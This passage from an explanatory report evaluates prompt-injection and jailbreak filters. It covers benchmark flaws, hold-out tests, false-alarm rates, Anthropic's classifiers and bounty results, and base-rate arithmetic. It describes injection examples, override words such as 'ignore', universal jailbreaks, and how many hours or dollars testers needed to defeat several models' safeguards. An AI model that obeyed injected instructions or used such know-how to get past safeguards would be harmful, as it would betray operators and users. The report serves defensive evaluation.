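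The project page *Indirect Prompt Injections* explains that the attacker's text in AgentDojo sometimes overwrites information the task needs. If a user asks for a summary of a hotel review and the injection has replaced the review, the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. The program that checks the agent's work can also reject a good answer that doesn't match the expected result closely enough. These problems affect agents with and without filters, so they probably make both of Meta's completion rates too low. They affect the difference between the two rates less.

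Attack success rates also don't show what happened to the suspicious text. *SecFid* gives the example of a model translating product reviews, one of which tells it to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. The model can obey the sentence, translate it like any other, or leave it out. Only the first counts as a successful attack, so the usual score treats a complete translation and one with a missing sentence as equally good. Similarly, if a filter drops a customer's whole email because a long forwarded conversation contains one suspicious line, the wholesaler's agent might never answer the customer's question, but a benchmark would record only that the attack failed.

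### Holding out whole datasets

Developers often take several public collections of text, train a filter on part of each, and test it on the rest. Fomin argues that this makes the test too easy, because every test example closely resembles examples in the training data.

Imagine a filter built from four collections:

| Collection | Label |
|---|---|
| Office emails | Harmless |
| General questions | Harmless |
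| Role-play jailbreaks | Attack |
| Emails with hidden instructions | Attack |

In an ordinary test, the developer trains the filter on 80% of each collection and tests it on the other 20%. If every email in the attack collection has the same unusual layout, the filter can get a nearly perfect score by recognising the layout, without learning anything about hidden instructions.

In a hold-out test, the developer trains the filter on three collections and tests it on the fourth, repeating this until each collection has been left out once. When the malicious emails are left out, every email in the training data is harmless, so the filter may let all the attacks through. It may instead flag ordinary mail when the office emails are left out, because every email in the training data is then an attack.

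Fomin did this with 18 collections containing about 105,000 texts, using the probe for Llama 3.1 8B described earlier. The probe's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary testing but 0.912 in hold-out testing. The chance of ranking a random attack below a random harmless text therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

The effect of leaving a collection out of the training data varied greatly. For office emails from the energy company Enron, the false positive rate was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav and by only 1.2 points on SafeGuard, both of which mix attacks with harmless prompts. Fomin used somewhat different samples for the two kinds of test, so the smallest differences mean little.

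A separate classifier identified which collection a text came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. But this doesn't prove that recognising collections caused the errors. When Fomin removed the features that seemed to depend on particular collections, the results barely changed. Seven standard methods for making classifiers work on unfamiliar data also failed to close the gap. The best of them improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

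Probes for three other models showed similar or larger gaps, of 8 to 16.5 points. The choice of model could also matter more than the average suggests. On one held-out collection of injections in tool results, the probe for Llama caught 98.9%, while a probe for the much smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. An operator therefore can't assume that a probe built for a new model will match another probe's results.

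Even this method can overstate how well a filter detects unfamiliar attacks. If two collections contain attacks written in the same way, leaving out one of them doesn't make its attacks unfamiliar.

### Harmful requests and injections

Fomin also tested existing filters, including Llama Guard 3, and a language model used as a judge. The table shows what share of each kind of text they flagged:

| Filter | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in outside content | Attempts to extract a password | Harmless text |
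|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| Deepset | 99.8% | 96.6% | Over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard 3 is excellent at finding harmful requests but poor at finding injections. For example, an injected instruction to forward a customer's order history contains no violence, weapons or other topic on its list of harms. ProtectAI has the opposite gap because it looks for attempts to manipulate a model, and a plain question about making a bomb isn't one. Its 0% on harmful requests therefore shows only that it has a different purpose.

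An operator who needs protection from both would have to install two filters. Together, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 would flag at most 3.4% of the harmless text in this test, the sum of their separate rates.

Training the probe on one kind of attack doesn't seem to help it much with another. When Fomin held out one collection of harmful requests at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of those requests on average. When Fomin held out both collections, leaving only other kinds of attack in the training data, it caught 44.6%.

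ProtectAI's 8% score on injections is a real weakness, since it is meant to detect them. Deepset's high recall is misleading because the filter also flags more than four in five harmless texts, and a program that flagged every text would score 100%. Fomin's summary reports that Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks, but the detailed results range from 96.6% to 100% depending on the kind of attack.

Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks here, compared with 97.5% in Meta's private test. Its threshold may be part of the reason, since it gave a false positive rate of 0.4% instead of 1%. Fomin's collections also include many attacks that never mention earlier instructions, which fall outside Meta's narrow definition. The filter's perfect score on password extraction has some outside support, since it caught 97.3% of a similar collection called Gandalf, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page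 *Prompt Guard*.

Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for agents, and the probe competes with the other filters. At a false positive rate of 3%, the probe caught more than twice as many injections as Llama Guard 3. But when Fomin raised the probe's threshold to match Prompt Guard's false positive rate of 0.4%, it caught only 20.5% of injections, while Prompt Guard caught 37.3%. This contradicts the paper's claim that the probe beats Prompt Guard on such injections at equal false positive rates.

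The comparison doesn't include Llama Guard 4. Protect AI's *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment* reports that Llama Guard 4, paired with the model Llama 4 Scout, blocked 66.2% of the attack prompts in the company's own library. Protect AI sells security products and makes the ProtectAI filter. The 66.2% figure doesn't measure how often Llama Guard 4 blocks harmless prompts.

### How wording changes a judge

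Using a general language model as a judge requires no training, but the results depend heavily on the instructions. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions and tested each on 10,054 texts, a mixture of injections and harmless prompts:

| Instructions | Injections caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request to classify the text | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions injections in outside content | 23.5% | 0.5% |
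| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Some of this variation is the usual trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. But mentioning the kind of attack reduced both, so an operator may be able to reduce one without increasing the other by writing clearer instructions.

The security analyst version flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection, so an operator like the wholesaler, whose agent mostly reads emails, could not use it despite its appealing overall results. Fomin also tried asking the judge to reason before answering, but on attack texts it always ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

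Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably do better with any of these instructions. An operator would still need to test the exact wording.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

Security staff, programmers and teachers often write words that also appear in attacks, such as "ignore", "override" or "system". Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether such words are enough to set off a filter. They used 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts and 113 harmless prompts that each contained three trigger words. They then removed the trigger words from the 113 prompts and tested them again:

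| Filter | Ordinary prompts flagged | Prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison because their prompts differ only in the trigger words. These words clearly mattered for ProtectAI, which raised fewer than half as many false alarms without them. For Prompt Guard 2, false alarms fell from about 13 prompts to two.

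Li and colleagues also compare the first two columns and conclude that trigger words raise false alarms by up to 50 points. The comparison exaggerates the words' effect, because the two sets contain different prompts. LakeraGuard's false-alarm rate was 49 points higher on the prompts with trigger words, but removing the words lowered it by only 11 points, so most of the difference must have come from something else in those prompts.

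Prompt Guard 2 did better on NotInject, a related set of harmless prompts, with a false positive rate of 3.2% according to the Mozilla.ai page. Li and colleagues put three trigger words in every prompt, which may explain their higher rate.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several classifiers on 694 prompts and tested them on three unfamiliar sets. The first combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions, the second combined injections with NotInject's harmless prompts, and the third was Qualifire, a larger set of injections and harmless prompts. Akinrele and Gowda measured recall at fixed false positive rates, which makes the classifiers easier to compare.

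One of the paper's best classifiers used DeBERTa, a type of small language model that Meta also used for Prompt Guard 2. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 74.4% of attacks similar to its training data, but only 33.7% of the harmful requests, 35.2% of the injections in the NotInject set and 9.8% of those in Qualifire. It was trained on just 694 prompts, so a commercial filter should be able to beat these figures.

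Akinrele and Gowda tested LLM Guard, an established filter toolkit that uses ProtectAI's classifier. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught only 0.3% of the attacks in the NotInject set, because the researchers had to set the threshold above the scores of almost all the real attacks to keep false alarms that low. On Qualifire, it caught 33.3% of attacks at the same false positive rate, slightly more than DeBERTa.

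On the NotInject set, a much simpler classifier, which only counted words and pairs of words, caught 75.2% of attacks at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 64.3% for DeBERTa. The same classifier caught only 27.7% on Qualifire, so the NotInject attacks apparently contained distinctive words.

DeBERTa's results on the NotInject set also varied greatly when Akinrele and Gowda repeated the experiment with different selections of training prompts. At a 5% false positive rate, its recall averaged 60% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points, so a single run could have made the classifier look excellent or nearly useless.

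All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the false positive rate using the test data itself, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the messages the filter will check.

### Injections in emails and tables

Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested ten free filters on injections that an agent might find while working. The attacks came from BIPIA, a public benchmark, and included 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables. The harmless examples were 11,248 prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix.

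Mozilla.ai reported recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct), from which the false positive rate can be calculated. A filter called PIGuard caught 10,800 malicious emails, or 96% of them. Its precision was 79%, so it raised about 13,670 alarms, of which about 2,870 were false. This means it wrongly flagged roughly 26% of the harmless prompts.

PIGuard flagged one harmless prompt in four, although Mozilla.ai concluded that it "performed admirably" and let harmless prompts through. Its precision looks good only because half of the texts in the email test were attacks. If only 1% were attacks, as on the hypothetical server described earlier, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

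The format of the document strongly affected how many injections some filters caught. Sentinel caught 82% of the injections in emails but only 2% of those in tables, and ProtectAI's rate fell from 58% to 4%. PIGuard was the only filter that did fairly well on both, at 96% and 94%.

Fomin's hold-out example helps explain a weakness in this test. All the malicious texts were emails or tables, while the harmless ones came from a collection of prompts, so a filter could score well by flagging anything that looks like an email. Testing the filter on harmless emails and tables, which are mostly what a working agent reads, would reveal this.

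Mozilla.ai also tested whether two small judge models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, could check that an agent had called the right tool with enough information. This tests for mistakes rather than attacks, and neither model was designed for it. Both did badly, and FlowJudge was also inconsistent. Across repeated runs on the same examples, its agreement with itself was only about 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It passed one correct tool call in one run and failed it in two others. An operator who used such a judge to approve actions might get different decisions on the same action.

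### Which results can be compared

The table lists the main results on recall and false alarms. An asterisk means the testers fixed the false positive rate and then measured recall. The rates for Mozilla.ai's test are calculated from its published precision and recall.

| Tester | Filter | Attacks | Recall | Harmless text | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Private set of jailbreaks | 97.5% | Private set | 1%* |
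| Meta | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Private set of jailbreaks | 88.7% | Private set | 1%* |
| Fomin | Prompt Guard 2 | Injections in outside content | 37.3% | Emails and prompts | 0.4% |
| Fomin | Llama Guard 3 | Injections in outside content | 27.4% | Emails and prompts | 3.0% |
| Fomin | ProtectAI | Injections in outside content | 8.0% | Emails and prompts | 4.2% |
| Fomin | Deepset | Injections in outside content | Over 99.9% | Emails and prompts | 82.4% |
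| Akinrele and Gowda | DeBERTa | Injections | 60.0% | NotInject | 5%* |
| Akinrele and Gowda | ProtectAI | Injections | 0.3% | NotInject | 5%* |
| Akinrele and Gowda | DeBERTa | Qualifire | 29.3% | Qualifire | 5%* |
| Akinrele and Gowda | ProtectAI | Qualifire | 33.3% | Qualifire | 5%* |
| Mozilla.ai | PIGuard | Injections in emails | 96% | WildGuardMix | About 26% |
| Mozilla.ai | Sentinel | Injections in emails | 82% | WildGuardMix | About 6% |
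| Mozilla.ai | ProtectAI | Injections in emails | 58% | WildGuardMix | About 25% |
| Mozilla.ai | PIGuard | Injections in tables | 94% | WildGuardMix | About 26% |
| Mozilla.ai | Sentinel | Injections in tables | 2% | WildGuardMix | About 6% |
| Mozilla.ai | ProtectAI | Injections in tables | 4% | WildGuardMix | About 25% |
| Li and colleagues | Prompt Guard 2 | None | – | Prompts with trigger words | 11.5% |
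| Li and colleagues | ProtectAI | None | – | Prompts with trigger words | 53.9% |

Two rows are comparable only if they have the same tester, the same attacks and the same harmless text. Even then, both the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless text flagged matter. In Fomin's test, Prompt Guard 2 caught more injections than Llama Guard 3 and raised fewer false alarms, so it was clearly better at that task. In Mozilla.ai's email test, PIGuard caught more attacks than Sentinel but flagged about four times as much harmless text, so neither is better for every operator. Sentinel might catch just as many attacks with a lower threshold.

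The filters in Akinrele and Gowda's results are the easiest to rank because they all have the same false positive rate. DeBERTa was far better than ProtectAI on NotInject and slightly worse on Qualifire. Li and colleagues included no attacks in their trigger-word test, so a filter that never flagged anything would have ranked first.

ProtectAI appears in four of these studies, so it best shows how much the choice of test matters. It flagged 4.2% of Fomin's harmless text, 13.8% of Li and colleagues' ordinary prompts and about 25% of Mozilla.ai's harmless prompts. Its recall on injections in outside content ranged from 4% in Mozilla.ai's tables to 58% in the emails. The testers prepared the texts in different ways and may have used different thresholds, so not all of this variation comes from the texts. But an operator who had read only one of these studies could easily have expected several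 times too many or too few false alarms.

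## Filters against human attackers and in live traffic

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one attack that works, so a benchmark score can overstate how much protection a filter gives. A filter that catches 990 of a benchmark's 1,000 attacks has 99% recall, but someone who finds one of the ten it misses can use that attack every day and share it.

Fixed test sets also go out of date. They contain attacks that worked on some earlier model, and a filter's developers may since have trained it on the same or similar attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, list the LlamaFirewall paper among the papers that relied on fixed test sets. When they adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

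Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence would fail given enough effort. An operator also needs to know how much effort that takes. A filter that raises the time needed from ten minutes to a week will put off many attackers, even if it eventually fails. Companies can measure this by paying people to break a filter and recording how long they take.

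### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

The fullest published results of this kind are for Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect Anthropic's Claude models. A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. The 2025 version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

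Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* to prevent universal jailbreaks, which they define as ways of prompting that reliably bypass a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject and produce detailed, specific harmful information. They argue that a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with nearly every step, so an occasional leaked answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak. If a process has ten steps and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). The argument is weaker for someone who already knows most of the steps, and a real attacker can keep retrying the ones that fail.

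The researchers recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for finding security flaws). They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. The testers had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for key details as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they summarise the effort as over 3,000 hours.

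None of the 113 jailbreaks that testers submitted worked on all ten questions, though nine worked on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no tester got more than six answers across all their attempts. One submission that had seemed to work on every question benefited from a mistake in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

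On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's own safety training. Adding the input classifier alone reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. But this prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it as a product.

The researchers then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. They tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The 86% rate is high partly because the researchers had removed attempts that failed even against a model without safety training. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was too small an increase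 to rule out chance.

This lower refusal rate and the result from the 183 testers therefore come from different systems. Anthropic did open the practical version to public attack for a week in February 2025, challenging people to get answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

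Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge over a few days. This count excludes everyone who failed the first question, and nearly 14,000 people tried in total. A popular service can also face many attackers at once, and one person's discovery can spread to everyone else.

The participants had some advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On its normal service, it could retrain the classifiers when it found a weakness and investigate people who repeatedly set them off.

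### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and had people attack it further. Testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight of a new set of questions, after 27 hours' work on average. The researchers then tried three newer designs: an exchange classifier, a two-stage cascade, and a final version that uses a probe as its first stage. They counted an attack as high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards:

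| Design | High-risk attacks | Attempts | Attacks per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The one high-risk attack must have gotten answers to six or seven of the questions, and its inventor needed 30 hours to find it.

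One success is too few for a precise comparison between designs. At the rate testers achieved against the rebuilt 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers had also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions by then.

The outcome also depends on who attacks the filter. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

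The final version costs about 40 times less to run than the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four designs, and about 29 times less than the rebuilt 2025 design. It adds very little to the cost of running the model.

The 0.05% refusal rate, or one query in 2,000, comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a company runs a new system on real traffic alongside the existing one, normally without letting it affect users. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the drop from 0.38% came before the new designs.

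Some of the flagged queries were probably harmful, so the true false positive rates may be lower than these percentages. The percentages also don't measure how much abuse the classifiers prevented, because a provider can count the queries its filter flags but not the attacks it misses.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models with their makers' cooperation. Anthropic says that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested several early versions of Constitutional Classifiers before the company used them on new models.

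AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested, but the effort required varied widely. For one leading model, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that gave access to information about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

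The companies' work on safeguards improved protection, but more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Attackers also improved, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that June with classifiers for cyber security, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Participants in a public bounty found no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours, but they found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, according to SC Media. Anthropic's own automated attacks on mostly simple hacking tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model.

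AISI made faster progress. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's report that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. CNAS doesn't say that this jailbreak was universal, so AISI's success may be consistent with the bounty result.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimated how many dollars an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

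| Tester | System | Effort to defeat the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Earlier leading model | 10 minutes |
| AISI | Leading model six months later | Over 7 hours |
| AISI, according to CNAS | GPT-5.5 | Within 6 hours |
| AISI, according to CNAS | Fable 5 | Hours for single exchanges, days for agent tasks |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| FAR.AI | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

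These results are based on different definitions of success. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, while Cunningham and colleagues required answers to all eight of their questions. FAR.AI's estimates are for an attacker with little skill who combines known techniques. For a well-defended model, hiring an expert for a few days might be cheaper than spending $14,000 on automated attempts.

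Attackers can choose the least protected model, so a company that makes its own model 200 times more expensive to break may prevent little harm overall if a similarly capable one can be broken for $58.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the bug-bounty firm 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew about on three Claude models. Of these, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The drop suggests real progress, but this is partly a fixed test, since people had found the jailbreaks before Fable 5 existed. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN could finish testing.

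### Filters in live services

Filters now run by default on some of the largest AI services. OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent launched with a two-stage filter for biology. Cunningham and colleagues compare this filter with their own. Anthropic also offers Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its stronger safeguards distinguish it from Mythos 5, a version of the same model for vetted partners, so cloud customers presumably get the classifiers by default too.

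The best-documented case of a live filter missing something began three days after Fable 5's launch. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

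The severity of the failure is still disputed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Neither account describes a criminal using the jailbreak or anyone suffering harm from it.

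Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure has the same weakness as a benchmark score because it measures protection against only one known attack. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic chose to accept many such mistakes. It designed its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A flagged request normally goes to a weaker Claude model instead of being refused, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

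A filter with a wide safety margin can block many harmless questions, as happened in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, so people who asked about their symptoms or laboratory results could be switched to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The classifier still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not rely on the model.

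Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects, according to early Anthropic figures reported by Tech Jacks Solutions. They probably interrupt far more legitimate work than the narrower system, which flagged 0.05% of queries, though the two rates can't be compared directly because a session can contain many queries.

Users can't report false alarms they don't know about. Anthropic at first hid its safeguards against the development of competing AI models, then made them visible after complaints. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". By September, the classifiers for Fable 5.1 caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin for cyber security because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking.

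### What carries over to a small operator

The wholesaler described earlier could put a downloadable filter in front of its chat page and its email agent. Anthropic's results make it plausible that the filter would stop some attacks, but the success rates Anthropic reported don't apply to this filter.

The wholesaler faces different attacks from those in the Constitutional Classifiers tests, which measured whether people could get weapons information from a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the tests did not cover other uses. Someone who wants weapons information has little reason to attack the wholesaler's chat page, because they can download a model that no longer refuses. An attacker is more likely to want something only the wholesaler has, such as its customer records.

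A filter can be strict about a narrow topic such as nerve agents because few customers have a legitimate reason to ask how to make them. Computer security is broader and harder to filter, since a request to find a vulnerability can come from a defender or an attacker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI needed about five hours to defeat safeguards against biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content.

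Downloadable filters such as Llama Guard 4 usually cover many categories, so the figures for a single well-defended subject are a poor guide to their performance. According to Anthropic's draft system for rating jailbreaks, its cyber classifiers exclude fraud that doesn't involve malware or hacking. Other classifiers may cover some of that fraud, but an operator worried about scam emails can't assume that a cyber filter will stop them.

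A small operator could get closer to Anthropic's approach by giving a guard model a narrow policy, such as the wholesaler's rule about customers' order data. The wholesaler knows exactly which emails are legitimate, so it could enforce the rule strictly without blocking much else.

**Secret and public classifiers.** People who attack Claude must send their attempts to Anthropic, which can log them and investigate the account. Sharma and colleagues told testers how their system was structured but withheld some details from the paper for security reasons. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard 4 and test unlimited attacks on their own computer, where no operator sees the failures. An attack that works there could also work on every server that uses the same filter with the same settings.

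An operator can keep its filter's policy and threshold private, which makes testing attacks on a copy of the filter less reliable. A small firm may also attract less determined attackers than a leading AI company. Neither advantage is certain, because an attacker can design one attack that works at many thresholds and send it to thousands of firms.

Anthropic's filters also benefit from resources that a small firm lacks. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data gave better protection. The second stage of the 2026 system is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far larger than Prompt Guard. The wholesaler also has no bounty programme to find new attacks.

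Anthropic had a retrained classifier ready 18 days after the government's order in June 2026. It had also doubled the number of staff working on its cyber safeguards in the month before launch. A self-hoster has to wait for the filter's maker to publish a new version, then notice and install it. Policy-based guard models are an exception because the operator can add a rule the same day, but that rule may not stop the next variation of the attack.

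The model behind the filter may also be weaker. Davies reports that AISI found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An operator that learns of a new jailbreak can replace its copy of the model only if a better version exists.

Some of Anthropic's engineering lessons apply to small operators. Any chat application could have the bug that kept sending text after a flag, and a benchmark of the classifier alone would miss it. The wholesaler could check for the bug by sending a harmless test phrase that its policy forbids and confirming that nothing reaches the screen after the filter flags it.

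**Account bans.** An imperfect filter can be much more useful if the operator suspends people who repeatedly trigger it. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks, each attempt is independent, and the model obeys everything that gets through. An attacker with unlimited attempts will need 20 tries on average to succeed. If the operator suspends the account after three flags, the attacker has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of succeeding before the suspension. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰), so the benefit depends on how hard it is to open another account.

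The wholesaler has only 12 employees, each with a login, so it could enforce a suspension more easily than Anthropic can. It would gain much less from blocking the sender of a malicious email, who can get a new address for free. The sender could also test messages on a downloaded copy of the filter first, and the firm might then receive only the email that works.

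## Mathematical limits on filters

Suspending people after three flags works only if most flags are correct. An employee who sends 50 harmless messages a day through a filter with a 1% false positive rate would trigger it about every two days and be suspended after about six. How often a flag is correct depends on both the filter's accuracy and how rare attacks are.

### Base rates

Let π be the share of requests that are attacks, *r* the filter's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Out of *N* requests, π*N* are attacks, and the filter flags *r*π*N* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are harmless, and it flags *f*(1 − π)*N* of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives:

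*share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)*

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and a filter catches 97.5% of attacks, as Prompt Guard 2 did in Meta's private test. A million requests contain 100 attacks, and the filter catches 97 or 98. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If the false positive rate is 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged, there are about 500 false alarms and about 1 alarm in 6 is real.

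| Attack frequency | Real alarms with a 1% false positive rate | Real alarms with a 0.05% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Better recall barely changes these numbers. Even if the filter caught every attack, the share of alarms that are real in the 1-in-10,000 case would rise only from 0.97% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the attack frequency.

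The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of failing to account for how rare something is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers write a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson thought security staff would soon ignore a detector that was wrong half the time. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested it in computer security.

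Prompt injection filters have the same problem. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89% of one filter's alarms were real when one text in 10 was an attack, but only 7% were real when one in 1,000 was. By the formula above, less than 1% would be real at one in 10,000. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares filters at a 1% false positive rate for this reason, though even 1% is too high if a person has to check the alarms.

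Splitting long documents into pieces can greatly increase false alarms. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a filter with a 1% false positive rate per piece would flag 98% of harmless 2,000-word documents split into 402 pieces. This assumes that errors are independent, but pieces that start about five words apart probably overlap, so the real figure would be lower. Under the same assumption, keeping false alarms to 1% of documents would require a false positive rate of about 0.0025% per piece.

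A filter whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if acting on each alarm takes little work. A person who spent one minute on each of the 10,100 alarms in the 1% example would need about 168 hours to review them all. Automatically sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, avoids that work.

### Adding a second check

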